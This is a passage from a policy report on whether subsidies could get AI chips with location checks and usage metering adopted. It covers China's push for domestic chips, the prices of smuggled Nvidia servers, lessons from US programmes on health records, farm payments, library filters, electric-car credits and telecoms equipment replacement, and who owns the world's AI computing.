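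That extra consumption offsets part of the discount. If an H20 data centre pays $100 for power, one with Chinese chips doing the same work would pay $130 to $150 before the discount and $65 to $75 after it. Its power bill would be 25 to 35% lower than the H20 data centre's.

The electricity discount is worth a modest amount per chip. Global Times' *China's southern power market opens, giving AI firms new leverage* reports that nine data centres in Guangdong recently bought power from neighbouring provinces for about 0.40 yuan per kilowatt-hour, roughly 0.13 yuan less than comparable local power. That puts the local price at about 0.53 yuan, and halving it would save about 4 US cents per kilowatt-hour. A chip that draws one kilowatt, including its share of the server and cooling, uses 8,760 kilowatt-hours a year, so the discount would be worth about $350 a year, or $1,750 over five years.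 The 35% American server credit in the earlier example would be worth $26,250 per chip.

Computing vouchers, which pay part of a company's bill for renting computing power, mostly help small companies. The Financial Times reported in early 2024 that at least 17 Chinese cities planned to give them to AI start-ups, typically worth $140,000 to $280,000 each. Shanghai announced another 600 million yuan of vouchers, about $84 million, in July 2025. At recent American prices, a typical voucher would rent two to four of Nvidia's B300 chips for a year. Vouchers favour domestic chips only if the data centres that accept them use those chips.

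Reuters reported on 5 November 2025 that Beijing had ordered state-funded data centres to use only domestic AI chips. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove any foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them, while officials would decide case by case on projects further along. The order was meant to support domestic suppliers, according to *Nvidia tells cloud partners to cap Chinese business at 49%, FT reports* (Stan, 2026). It covered a large market, since Reuters found that AI data-centre projects had attracted more than $100 billion in state funding since 2021.

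Beijing used other means to influence companies that build with their own money. In August 2025 it told technology companies to stop using the H20, Fortune (2025) reported. Another Fortune (2025) article said officials had put the most pressure on companies affiliated with the government. Chinese companies also need Beijing's approval to import the Nvidia chips that American law allows them to buy, according to The Standard's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds*.

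China has not fully succeeded in compelling its public institutions to use domestic chips. Tom's Hardware's *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* reports, citing the Washington Post, that procurement records show Chinese public institutions ordering Nvidia hardware that the United States bars from export to China.

### How far domestic chips have advanced

Estimates of market share differ widely because analysts count different things.

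| Analyst | What it measures | 2025 | 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IDC | Data-centre AI chips shipped | Nvidia about 64% in the first half, implied by IDC's growth rates | Nvidia 34% in the first half |
| Bernstein | Value of sales | Nvidia 40% | Nvidia 8%, or 30–35% if H200 sales went ahead (forecasts) |
| TrendForce | High-end chips | Chinese designers 45% | Chinese designers nearly 90% (forecast) |

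The TrendForce figures come from Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*, which adds that as recently as December 2025 TrendForce had forecast only about 50% for 2026. Bernstein's two scenarios appear in ServerNews' *Huawei сравняла долю с NVIDIA на китайском рынке ИИ-чипов*. Nvidia's H200 is older and less powerful than its B300.

IDC's numbers are the most useful because they cover past shipments. Nvidia shipped 678,000 chips in China in the first half of 2026, 44% fewer than a year earlier. Huawei shipped 572,000, up from just over 300,000. IDC did not say which Nvidia products it counted or whether it included smuggled ones. In May, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, put the company's share at zero, perhaps because he was leaving out its less advanced chips.

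Li (2026) reports in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* that the domestic share had passed 50% by July, but that Nvidia still led in training the most capable models. Market share is therefore a poor guide to who supplies the chips for the training runs that a regulator would most want to see.

### How much of this did the subsidies cause?

According to IDC's figures, Nvidia's half-yearly shipments fell by about 530,000 while its competitors' combined shipments rose by about 640,000. Together, these changes cut Nvidia's share from 64% to 34%. Either change alone would have cut it to just under 50%.

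Nvidia lost those sales mainly because of government restrictions. Washington stopped H20 exports in April 2025 and later allowed them again, but Beijing then told companies not to buy the chip. The two governments also delayed the H200. By April 2026 they had both approved exports but still disagreed about the conditions, so none had shipped, according to The Standard's *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at US$1 million in China*. Stan (2026) reported in *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue* that the first H200s arrived in August. By late November Nvidia had stopped selling them in China, according to Eastland.

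Subsidies may have helped Nvidia's competitors grow, but other factors did too. Companies that could not get Nvidia chips had to buy alternatives, as did state-funded data centres. Huawei's chips also became more useful in April 2026, when DeepSeek released a model tailored to them. Chinese cloud companies brought forward their orders, and the price of Huawei's Ascend 950PR rose by about 20%, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*.

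That price rise suggests that Huawei's main constraint is production. It aimed to make about 750,000 of the chips in 2026. Its suppliers would struggle to produce that many, and even that would not meet demand. When a factory already sells everything it can make, an electricity discount changes who gets the chips and perhaps what they pay, but not how many are made. In the longer run, higher profits could pay for more factories.

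Bernstein forecast that Nvidia's 2026 share would be 22 to 27 percentage points higher if H200 sales went ahead than if they did not. The electricity discounts would presumably have existed in both cases, so the difference gives a rough sense of how much export permission matters. But these are forecasts, and nobody has published an estimate that isolates the effect of the discounts.

Chinese companies' orders are better evidence that the subsidies did not change their preferences. By November 2026, a year after the discounts became public, Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and others had ordered about 6 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 chips, worth roughly $70 billion, according to The Standard's *Nvidia China clients to get 1pc of ordered RTX chips*. They expected to receive only about 1% of them in the following months. These orders are one and a half times the roughly 4 million AI chips sold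 in China in 2025. Real demand may be much lower, since buyers often over-order when they expect rationing, but a company satisfied with Huawei's chips would have little reason to order Nvidia's.

The latest shift to domestic chips also followed a restriction rather than a subsidy. Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance began moving their 2027 hardware budgets to domestic chips after the US remote-access rule took effect in November, according to Reuters reporting cited in *美封殺AI算力 輝達伺服器傳中國黑市炒至300萬美元* (方, 2026).

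In China, government orders and chip shortages seem to have pushed large buyers toward domestic chips, and the electricity discount covered part of the cost. A Western government could likewise use subsidies to make a legal requirement easier to bear. It would probably need less money and coercion, because switching from Nvidia to Huawei means rewriting software and accepting weaker chips, whereas a location check barely affects the buyer's work. But it could not order private companies to comply as freely as Beijing does.

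### What buyers pay for a chip they cannot lawfully import

The prices of smuggled chips show how much some Chinese buyers want the hardware that American rules keep from them. The price of a B300 server, which contains eight chips, has risen much faster in China than in the United States.

| Period | Price in China | Price in the United States | Gap per chip |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Late 2025 | About $570,000 | About $500,000 | About $9,000 |
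| April 2026 | About $1 million | About $550,000 | About $56,000 |
| Early November 2026 | $2.8 million | Up to $600,000 | $275,000 |
| Late November 2026 | $3 million to $3.4 million | $500,000 to $600,000 | $300,000 to $360,000 |

The first two rows come from Reuters' sources, as reported by The Standard. The $2.8 million figure comes from Downing (2026), *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, and the American prices in the last two rows come from Tom's Hardware.

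In early November the gap was at least $2.2 million per server, more than ten times the $210,000 from the 35% server credit. The invented reseller in the earlier example stood to gain $10,000 per chip by avoiding governed hardware. The real gap was close to that in late 2025 and grew about thirtyfold within a year.

Much of this price gap reflects scarcity, so it does not directly estimate v, the value of being unmonitored to the company that ends up running the server. A buyer's wish for privacy is unlikely to have grown thirtyfold in a year, but supply shrank sharply. Prices jumped after American prosecutors charged people linked to Supermicro in March 2026, and again as Nvidia and the Commerce Department restricted overseas sales and rentals in November.

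Part of the price of smuggled chips pays for legal risk. Traders can go to prison in the United States, and Singapore has arrested three people in a smuggling case. China does not ban the trade, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese companies allegedly smuggled in $1bn worth of Nvidia AI chips*, but many large Chinese companies avoid owning the hardware directly because they fear American sanctions. Middlemen also take a share. Nvidia's refusal to service smuggled servers pushes the price down, because it makes them worth less to a buyer than legal ones.

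Estimating v would require prices from the same market for the same chip with its location check on and with it off. Chinese buyers do not have that choice, and many might willingly run a location check if it got them a B300 for $600,000.

The highest quotes may also exceed what anyone pays. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia's restricted AI servers advertised for $3 million in China* reports that the New York Post could not verify the listings it found, and that people in the trade warned that some sellers were middlemen or scammers. According to 方, resellers in Shenzhen told the South China Morning Post that B300 servers had sold out, so the $3 million quotes may be for servers that few resellers have.

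Rents are another reason for doubt. In April, a B300 server in China rented for up to 190,000 yuan a month, or about $27,000. At that rent, a $1 million server would earn back its price in about three years, before electricity and other costs, while a $2.8 million server would take nearly nine. Rents rose by almost 10% in the second half of November and may have risen earlier, but they would have had to almost triple since April to keep pace with the price.

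### How many chips are smuggled

The number of smuggled chips is even less certain than their prices. In a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, Grunewald and Fist estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000.

Later evidence counts money, not chips:

- The Financial Times found that at least $1 billion of banned Nvidia chips reached China in three months of 2025. Servers with eight B200 chips, the generation just before the B300, then sold for $420,000 to $490,000, so the total would equal about 16,000 to 19,000 chips if all of them were B200s.
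- American prosecutors have charged Supermicro employees over about $2.5 billion of servers. At $500,000 each, that would be 5,000 servers with 40,000 chips. The charges concern one alleged operation, and a court has yet to rule on them.

Both figures are probably large undercounts, since they include only what journalists or prosecutors could document. Huang conceded under oath on 1 December 2026 that some Nvidia chips had been diverted to China, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*, but the admission did not include a number.

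The flow of smuggled chips may now be shrinking. One trader told the New York Post that supplies in China could run out within two or three months. Traders benefit when buyers hurry, but Nvidia's halt to Southeast Asian shipments makes the prediction plausible.

### What Western money can do about these buyers

Outbidding smugglers would be very expensive. If 140,000 chips a year went to China in eight-chip servers, covering a price gap of $2.2 million per server would cost $38.5 billion a year, about as much as the CHIPS Act's total budget for factory grants. The gap would narrow if that many chips were on sale, so the real cost might be lower, but the payments would also attract people who had never planned to smuggle.

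The threat of losing a subsidy is just as weak. Suppose a foreign data centre receives the $210,000 credit for each server, and a trader offers $2 million above the normal price for one. Even if an inspector were certain to notice the missing server, the data centre would still be $1.79 million ahead after repaying the credit. Prosecution and the loss of all future Nvidia supplies are much stronger deterrents, but only if somebody detects the sale.

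Governments can fund the detection of smuggled chips cheaply. CSIS estimates that a worldwide network for checking chips' locations would cost at most $12.5 million a year, which is less than the price gap on six B300 servers. Subsidies can also persuade honest neoclouds to install the checks, which makes chips that don't respond easier to notice. Although these measures wouldn't influence smugglers directly, they would make it harder for them to find chips whose disappearance would go unnoticed.

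A Western grant could hardly outweigh Beijing's control over what large Chinese companies import, and Congress would not pay them anyway. Permission to buy better chips would appeal to them far more. If Washington offered B300s with location verification at the normal price, many companies would probably want to accept, judging by the RTX orders.

But Beijing would have to agree, and it has already questioned Nvidia about possible backdoors. The H200 took months to ship even after both governments had approved it. Congress is also considering tighter limits on sales to China. The AI Overwatch Act, which lawmakers plan to attach to the same defence bill as the Chip Security Act, would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips for at least 18 months, according to Eastland.

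Huang argues that keeping Nvidia out gives Huawei a protected home market in which to grow and improve its chips. Supporters reply that the controls have slowed China's progress. Huawei can't quickly make enough chips to replace the ones the controls block, which strengthens the case for the controls for now. The argument for selling will grow stronger if SMIC, the foundry that makes Huawei's chips, succeeds in its plan to expand advanced production fivefold in two years. By then, Chinese companies may need American chips less, and an offer of governed ones would appeal to them less.

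## What conditions achieved in other subsidy programmes

In China, subsidies, government orders and shortages all pushed buyers in the same direction, so nobody can say how much the subsidies achieved on their own. Some older American programmes that tied public money to a technology or practice offer clearer evidence. Most hospitals and farmers accepted the conditions. Some libraries went without the money, and many car buyers found a way to get it without meeting the conditions. Small telecoms companies removed Chinese equipment only when they had both an order and the money to pay for it.

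### Hospitals that took the money

The HITECH Act of 2009 paid American hospitals to adopt electronic health records. To qualify, a hospital had to show "meaningful use" of a certified system, for example by having doctors order drugs electronically. Payments lasted up to four years and fell each year by a quarter of the first payment, so four years of payments came to 2.5 times the first. From October 2014, Medicare, the federal health insurer for older people, also paid less to hospitals that did not show meaningful use, according to CMS's *2017 Medicare Electronic Health Record (EHR) Incentive Program Payment Adjustment for Hospitals* (2016).

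Julia Adler-Milstein and Ashish Jha compared 4,268 hospitals eligible for the payments with 851 ineligible ones. Only short-term acute-care hospitals were eligible, so the comparison group consisted of other kinds, such as psychiatric and rehabilitation hospitals. The share of eligible hospitals with electronic records rose by 3.2 percentage points a year before the payments began and by 14.2 points a year afterwards, according to the University of Michigan's *Program that paid hospitals to adopt electronic records delivers dramatic results* (2017). Among ineligible hospitals, the yearly rise went from 0.1 to 3.3 points. The yearly rise therefore grew by 11 points among eligible hospitals and 3.2 among ineligible ones, and Adler-Milstein and Jha credit the Act with the difference of about 8 points.

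Over the five years from 2011 to 2015, that adds up to about 40 percentage points. *Forecasting the Maturation of Electronic Health Record Functions Among US Hospitals* puts adoption at 83.8% in 2015, so on this estimate nearly half of the hospitals with electronic records had them because of the Act. The government spent about $21 billion, or roughly $12 million per additional hospital.

Dranove, Garthwaite and colleagues (2014), in *Investment Subsidies and the Adoption of Electronic Medical Records in Hospitals*, found a much less favourable result. They studied independent hospitals and counted only advanced systems, in which doctors write their notes or orders electronically. They compared hospitals that stood to receive large payments relative to their operating costs with those that stood to receive small ones. By 2011, 77% of the hospitals had signed up for an advanced system, and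 they estimate that 67% would have done so without the Act. Only about 13% of the adopters were therefore additional, and each additional adopter cost the government $48 million. Advanced systems generally cost more than $10 million, and some cost much more, but $48 million would more than pay for an expensive one. They also project that adoption would have reached 77% by 2013 without the Act, two years later than it did.

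The two estimates differ partly because Dranove and colleagues' estimate stops in 2011, the first year of payments, and misses the hospitals that adopted later. Adler-Milstein and Jha's estimate may be too high, because it uses psychiatric hospitals that had barely begun to adopt electronic records to judge what acute-care hospitals would have done without subsidies. Their estimate also includes the effect of the Medicare cuts, which ineligible hospitals did not face. Adoption rose from 59% in 2013 to 75% in 2014, the year the cuts began, according to AJMC's *EHR Adoption in US Hospitals Progresses, but Challenges Persist*. Hospitals that started in 2014 or later also received smaller Medicare payments, so the rise could be a response to the cuts or to the deadline for full payments.

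If a $1,000 subsidy for governed chips had the additionality found in these two estimates, each additional governed chip would cost between $2,100 and $7,700. In the hypothetical market of a million chips, where additionality was 5%, each cost $19,000.

Hospitals had their own reasons to want electronic records, and the average hospital without an advanced system could expect $5.3 million towards the cost. Health Data Management's *HITECH proves pivotal to hospital EHR adoption* reports that for-profit hospitals responded especially strongly. Location software is similarly attractive to neoclouds because it costs little and helps them monitor their chips. But hospitals also depended on Medicare for much of their income, and no government buys enough computing to have similar leverage over a hyperscaler.

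High participation did not guarantee good use. *The digital divide among U.S. Hospitals delivering health services to populations* reports that 98% of hospitals took part, but that some critics called the result "check the box" compliance. Hospitals had to show that they collected data and sent secure emails, whether or not this improved care. A chip subsidy could fail in the same way if it paid operators for sending location reports but nobody investigated missing ones.

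### Farmers with a lot to lose

American farmers must follow an approved conservation plan on highly erodible cropland, and must not drain wetlands to grow crops, to receive most federal farm payments. A farmer who breaks these rules on even a few acres risks losing some or all of the payments, according to USDA Economic Research Service's *Farm Program Changes Could Affect Environmental Compliance Incentives*. About 100 million acres, a quarter of US cropland, are highly erodible. Taxpayers for Common Sense reports that the rules cover 85% of those acres because their farmers receive subsidies.

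That coverage is high for a condition that applies to the whole farm. In the earlier example of a company-wide condition, an operator with one subsidised site left the programme because it would have had to convert 70,000 chips elsewhere. Farm payments generally grow with the size of the farm, so a farmer who must protect more land also has more money to lose. A chip subsidy that covered an operator's whole fleet could support a company-wide condition in the same way, though it would cost far more than a subsidy for one site.

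In *Conservation Compliance*, Claassen, Bowman and colleagues (2017) measured the strength of each farm's incentive by comparing the payments it would lose by breaking the rules with the cost of compliance. They did not compare farms in the programme with similar farms outside it. They had no hard data on the cost of compliance, so they used the rent on the land as an upper limit, because a farmer could always comply by not planting the land, which would cost no more than the rent.

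Agri-Pulse's *Insurance conservation rule helps protect fragile land* reports that, at low crop prices, the payments at stake clearly exceeded this limit on 47% of highly erodible land, or more than 42 million acres. Most farmers can probably comply for less than the full rent, so the true share is likely higher. *Conservation Compliance in the Crop Insurance Era* (Claassen and Bowman, 2017) concludes that the condition has significantly reduced erosion on highly erodible cropland.

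The incentive to comply changes with crop prices. Claassen and colleagues explain that most commodity payments arrive when prices or revenues are low, whereas crop insurance subsidies rise with prices because the insured crop is worth more. When prices are high, a farmer has the most to gain from planting a fragile hillside and few commodity payments to lose, though the insurance subsidy offsets some of this. A fixed payment of $1,000 per chip would have the same weakness as commodity payments, because it would matter least when chips were most valuable. A tax deduction based on the chip's price would keep up with its value better.

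Congress exempted crop insurance from the condition in 1996 so that more farmers would buy it, and reversed the exemption in 2014, according to the National Sustainable Agriculture Coalition, which supports applying the condition to insurance. The 2014 law also ended some other payments that carried the condition, and Claassen and Bowman estimate that the total at stake stayed about the same. In 2017 the chairman of the Senate Agriculture Committee still called the insurance requirement "unneeded, costly, burdensome". Agencies that promote chip exports or factory construction would face similar pressure, because dropping a condition can attract more applicants.

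### Libraries that went without

The Federal Communications Commission, the US telecoms regulator, runs the E-rate programme, which gives schools and libraries discounts on communications services. Under a law passed in 2000, a library that takes discounts for internet access or internal networks must install filters against obscene images on all its computers, including those used by adults. The Supreme Court upheld the condition for libraries by six votes to three in 2003, according to Funds For Learning's *Supreme Court Reinstates CIPA for Libraries*.

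Most public libraries used E-rate, but the participation figures don't show how many accepted its filtering condition. *New Data* (2014), from IMLS, the federal agency for museums and libraries, reports that more than 90% of public libraries used E-rate at some point between 2002 and 2012. infoDOCKET's *IMLS Releases New Data Showing More than 90% of Public Libraries* (2014) puts the number of participants at 15,551, compared with 16,536 libraries counted in a 2012 national census. These participants include libraries that claimed only one discount in the 11 years and libraries that claimed only for their telephone bills, which required no filter.

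Participation also varied widely between states. It was 13% in New Hampshire, 21% in South Dakota and 51% in Texas, but about 100% in Arizona, Maine and South Carolina. The same federal condition applied everywhere, so it can't explain these differences by itself. Local opinion about filters, the size of internet bills and state help with applications may have mattered.

Funds For Learning, a consultancy that helps E-rate applicants, more recently reviewed over 32,000 schools and libraries and found that 35% of those eligible did not use their discounts for internal network equipment between 2021 and 2025. Libraries used less of the available money than schools did, and the consultancy names concerns about filtering as one reason. No study separates those concerns from the effect of paperwork and small discounts. A better test would compare how often the same libraries claimed telephone and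 internet discounts in the years when E-rate offered both, because only the internet discounts required filters.

The libraries with the strongest objections could refuse the discount because they often had little to lose. Suppose a small library's internet access costs $2,000 a year and it qualifies for a 60% discount. Refusing would lose it $1,200 a year but save it the cost of the filter and the application. A library committed to open access might well refuse. Yet the condition would have made the most difference at such libraries, since those that wanted filters would have installed them anyway.

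The filtering condition can be quite mild for libraries that accept the money. The American Library Association (2017) explains that libraries may let adults choose unfiltered access on the screen, and that the FCC declined to define how effective a filter must be. This leniency probably kept some reluctant libraries in the programme, but it also meant that the discounts led to less filtering. A research computer's operator could weaken usage metering in the same way by letting users switch it off whenever they objected.

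### Leasing around the sourcing rules

The history of the American electric-car credit, discussed earlier as an example of low additionality and an avoided condition, shows how the loophole arose. The credit was worth up to $7,500. From August 2022, a purchased car had to be assembled in North America, and from April 2023 its battery also had to meet sourcing rules. Congress created a separate credit for commercial vehicles without these conditions. In late December 2022, the Treasury announced that leasing companies could claim the commercial credit for cars they leased to ordinary drivers.

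The announcement followed complaints from allied countries whose carmakers had lost access to the purchase credit, according to Marketplace's *Why more people are leasing electric vehicles in the U.S* (2023). Leases soon rose from less than 10% of new electric cars to 35–40%. Allies could make similar complaints if a governance condition shut out their chip designers, and officials might respond with a similar exception.

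Allcott and colleagues measured the effect by comparing electric cars with gasoline cars in monthly registration and price data for 2022 and 2023. Leasing of electric models assembled outside North America rose 40 to 45 percentage points more than leasing of gasoline cars, compared with 20 to 30 points more for most other electric models. Leasing of Tesla and General Motors cars changed little until late 2023, when Tesla began offering lease rebates.

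For some models, the price of leasing fell by $5,000 or more relative to buying. Allcott and colleagues attribute 85% of the overall shift to leasing to the sourcing rules and 15% to income limits, which applied to buyers but not to people who leased. Gasoline cars are an imperfect comparison group because the credits could change their sales too, but this could hardly explain such a large shift to leasing among electric cars.

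The leasing route wasted public money and also drew buyers away from American electric cars, because many people who leased a foreign car through it would otherwise have bought an American electric car, or a foreign one without a subsidy. Allcott and colleagues estimate that the route produced 45 to 68 cents of benefit per dollar of public money. The credits as a whole produced $1.11 to $1.28 of benefit to the United States per dollar, compared with having no credits.

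Drivers could easily switch to leasing because they got the same car under a different contract. A few dealers suggested leasing a car and buying it soon afterwards, though this seems to have been rare, judging by registration data from Texas. Carmakers would have had to build or convert factories, which takes years, and the study's two years of data can't show how many would eventually have done so. Congress ended the credits in September 2025.

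AI developers can similarly choose between buying chips, leasing servers and renting computing time. If a tax credit required governance features in purchased servers but a separate voucher paid for any rented ones, a developer could avoid the condition by renting the same computing. The voucher could even reduce the number of governed chips by drawing customers away from operators that had complied. Attaching the condition to the chip, however the customer pays for it, would close this loophole.

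### Telecoms companies under orders

Congress created a programme under a 2019 law to reimburse telecoms companies, most of them small, for removing, replacing and destroying Huawei and ZTE equipment. The FCC also ordered companies to remove the equipment if they receive its subsidies for phone and internet service. A company that accepted reimbursement had to remove all its Huawei and ZTE equipment.

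Congress originally provided $1.9 billion, only 38% of the $4.98 billion in company cost estimates that the FCC considered reasonable, according to the FCC's *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program Eighth Report* (2026). Companies repeatedly told the FCC that they lacked the money to finish. In December 2024 Congress let the agency borrow the missing $3.08 billion, and in spring 2025 the FCC raised funding to the full amount for companies with up to two million customers. They then had until 8 May 2026 to finish.

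By June 2026, companies had certified that they had finished 53 of 126 projects, up from 13 in the FCC's December 2025 report, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Nearly Half of Rip and Replace Projects Done, FCC Tells Congress* (2026). The Rip and Replace programme has no comparison group, so the evidence is only a change over time. Full funding came with a new deadline, and the figures can't separate their effects.

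The slow progress before 2025 suggests that the order was not enough without adequate funding. Funding alone would probably have failed too, though nobody has tested this. In the earlier inequality, reimbursement makes s roughly equal to c. A company gains little for itself by replacing equipment that already works, so even modest disruption would be reason enough to refuse.

Even with full funding, about 35% of the companies still working said in their latest updates that they had trouble getting replacement equipment, up from 17% six months earlier, and about 15% reported labour shortages. The FCC granted extensions to most of the companies that missed the deadline.

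The FCC's penalties also range from mild to severe, whereas a factory grant can require full repayment. The agency proposed a $14,000 fine for a company that refused to let inspectors into two sites. A company that breaks the rules and fails to fix the problem must repay everything it received and could lose its other FCC subsidies.

Congress could pay for AI chip replacements in much the same way if it ordered operators to retire older chips that can't produce attestations. But the telecoms programme had finished fewer than half its projects six years after the law took effect, and most AI chips would be obsolete after that long. A government would do better to estimate the cost first and have the full budget ready when it issues the order. The money need not all come from taxes. The FCC repaid its $3.08 billion loan after an auction of radio frequencies raised $3.57 billion, according to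 Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Returns $3.08 Billion to Treasury after Spectrum Auction Pays Off Rip-and-Replace* (2026).

### What decides the pattern

| Pattern | Where it appeared | What produced it | A similar case for AI chips |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wide take-up | Hospital records, farm payments | The recipient benefits from the practice, or would lose a lot of money by refusing | Location software for neoclouds that want to monitor their chips |
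| Exit by those most opposed | Library filters | Small payments and objections of principle | Usage metering as a condition of a small award of research computing |
| Use of an unconditioned route | Electric cars | The same product and subsidy are available under another contract | A credit with conditions for purchased servers but not for rented ones |
| Payment that works only beside a mandate | Huawei and ZTE equipment | Replacement is expensive and brings the owner little benefit | Retiring older chips that can't produce attestations |

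A programme can change from one pattern to another. If Congress exempted crop insurance again, more farmers might be able to afford to leave, as libraries did. If the Treasury had not opened the leasing route, some drivers would have bought cars that met the sourcing rules and others would have gone without the credit.

Anyone designing a chip subsidy should first check whether recipients could get it without meeting the condition, because a larger subsidy would not close that route. A bigger electric-car credit, for example, would also have made leasing more attractive, and leasing was the way around the condition. After that, the main question is how much a recipient would lose by refusing the subsidy, compared with the cost of meeting the condition. If it would lose very little by comparison, the government may need a mandate.

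The hospital and telecoms programmes both combined money with pressure, but the timing differed. Hospitals could collect payments from 2011 and did not face Medicare cuts until late 2014. Telecoms companies were under an order years before they had enough money to carry it out. For chips, the hospital sequence seems safer, because operators could install and test the feature while the government was paying and would face the penalty only after the faults were known.

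### How far the comparison goes

The AI chip market has far fewer sellers than most of these markets. Dranove and colleagues worried that suppliers of hospital record systems would raise their prices and keep much of the subsidy, because the seven largest had 75% of the market. Nvidia has more power over prices than any of those suppliers had. But Nvidia could also put a feature in most new AI chips by itself, while no single company could have computerised most of America's hospitals.

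The buyers are also much larger. Adler-Milstein and Jha could average over thousands of hospitals, so no single hospital's decision mattered much. A programme for hyperscalers would have only a few participants, so one company's decision could change the result. Researchers would have no comparison group of similar companies outside the programme. A hyperscaler could also negotiate an exemption that a rural library could not.

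HITECH brought adoption forward by about two years, which is a short time in the life of a hospital but up to half the useful life of many AI chips. A similar gain for chips would matter most for features that nobody can add once the chip is finished.

Strong demand makes a subsidy's effects harder to measure. The average Tesla ordered in July 2022 took about 200 days to arrive, compared with about 25 days a year later. Allcott and colleagues therefore treated their price estimates with caution and based their main model on summer 2023, when the market was calmer. The AI chip market may not have a similarly calm period, so an evaluator could mistake the effects of a shortage for those of a subsidy.

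The biggest difference is that few recipients in these programmes had much to gain by hiding what they did. A library that wanted unfiltered computers could decline the discount, and a driver who preferred a foreign car could openly lease one. A smuggler has to hide where a server has gone, and in November 2026 sellers in China were asking over $2 million more for an eight-chip server than it cost in the United States. The five programmes are therefore a better guide to how neoclouds and universities would respond than to how smugglers would.

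## How much computing each lever reaches, and whose

Five companies own most of the world's AI computing, so a chip programme could sign up hundreds of recipients and still reach very little of it.

### Who owns AI computing and who uses it

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. It measures computing in H100-equivalents, so a chip twice as fast as an H100 at 8-bit arithmetic counts as two. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

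| Owner | H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | Share of total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Five US hyperscalers | About 14 million | 71% |
| Chinese companies, excluding smuggled chips | About 1 million | Just over 5% |
| CoreWeave, the largest neocloud | About 850,000 | About 4% |
| xAI, an AI developer that has since merged with SpaceX | About 550,000 | About 3% |
| Everyone else | Over 3 million | About 17% |

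The Chinese figure comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), and the figures for CoreWeave and xAI come from Epoch AI's *Methodology*. The last row is the remainder. Neoclouds may own most of it, but governments, universities and companies such as Tesla also own some. Smuggled chips belong in this row too. Epoch AI estimates that 300,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents reached China illegally in 2024 and 2025, or 1.5% to 8% of the world total. Most seem to have passed through server makers or smaller Asian cloud companies.

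There seems to be no 2026 estimate of how much computing governments and universities own. The best baseline is Pilz and colleagues' *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which found that the public share of AI supercomputer performance fell from about 60% in 2019 to about 15% in 2025. Companies' share rose from less than 40% to about 80%, and the rest had mixed ownership.

The true public share is probably far below 15%. The data cover only 10 to 20% of the world's AI supercomputing, and governments publish more about their machines than companies do. If Pilz and colleagues had found every public machine, the public share would be 15% of that 10 to 20%, or 1.5 to 3%. The share has probably fallen since, because the leading company machines were growing by a factor of 2.7 a year and the leading public ones by 1.9.

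Individual research computers are smaller still. Isambard-AI's 5,448 chips come to about 0.03% of the world total at the end of 2025. The 100,000 Blackwell GPUs planned for Solstice would equal about 250,000 H100s, or a little over 1% of that total. If the world total triples in 2026, as it did in 2025, Solstice's share would fall to about 0.4%.

The companies that train the most capable models often don't own the chips they use. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* credits rented computing to the cloud company, so OpenAI and Anthropic barely appear in the ownership figures. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates what the leading developers were using in December 2025:

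- OpenAI: 1.7 million H100-equivalents
- Google DeepMind: 1.6 million
- Anthropic: 1.2 million
- Meta Superintelligence Labs: 1 million
- SpaceXAI, formerly xAI: 0.6 million

These add up to about 6.1 million, or 38% of the roughly 16 million that Epoch AI thinks were running at the time. The estimates are rough, and Google DeepMind's could be from 1 million to 2.5 million.

The gap between owners and users matters because the owner receives the tax relief and switches on the features, while a regulator wants to know what the developer is doing. The user can also change. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a Memphis data centre with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, which xAI had built for its own use. If xAI had accepted usage metering only for its own training runs, the metering would have ended when Anthropic started using the chips, whereas a condition attached to the chips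 would have continued to apply.

### Public money beside private spending

After the first quarter of 2026, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend roughly $725 billion that year on buildings and equipment. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) put the figure at $720–740 billion in late October, up from at least $640 billion in January. The four companies spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter. The Financial Times count, cited in Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, was lower, at $207 billion, apparently because it left out some of Amazon's leases.

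Much of this money does not buy chips. Google spent about 65% of its third-quarter investment in technical infrastructure on servers and networking, and the rest on data centres. Amazon's cloud division accounted for $51.1 billion of the $78.7 billion that Fitzgerald counts for the company, which also builds warehouses. If the other three companies divided their infrastructure spending as Google did, and Amazon's cloud division kept its share, the four would spend about $425 billion on servers and networking in 2026. Some of those servers do ordinary work such as storing files.

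The $39 billion for CHIPS Act factory grants equals what the four companies spent in about 17 days of the third quarter. If Commerce paid it out evenly over eight years, it would pay less than $5 billion a year, or about 0.7% of what the four plan to spend in 2026.

Public computing budgets are even smaller. Britain's new supercomputer will cost £750 million (roughly $1 billion), which the four companies spend in less than half a day. The National Science Foundation is paying $35 million for a centre to run NAIRR, equal to about 20 minutes of the companies' spending, though NAIRR also relies on hardware that its partners contribute.

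Tax relief is different because it grows with private spending. In the earlier example, deducting the whole cost of a $600,000 server in its first year was worth $15,600, or 2.6% of the price. At that rate, the deduction on $425 billion of equipment would be worth about $11 billion a year. The true figure is lower, since many of the servers are abroad or contain no AI chips, but it could still exceed a year of factory grants.

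That relief may matter more to the companies than it used to. Fitzgerald reports that Amazon, Google and Meta spent more cash in the third quarter than their businesses brought in. But heavy investment could also eliminate their taxable profits, which would weaken the condition.

### Which buyers matter for which aim

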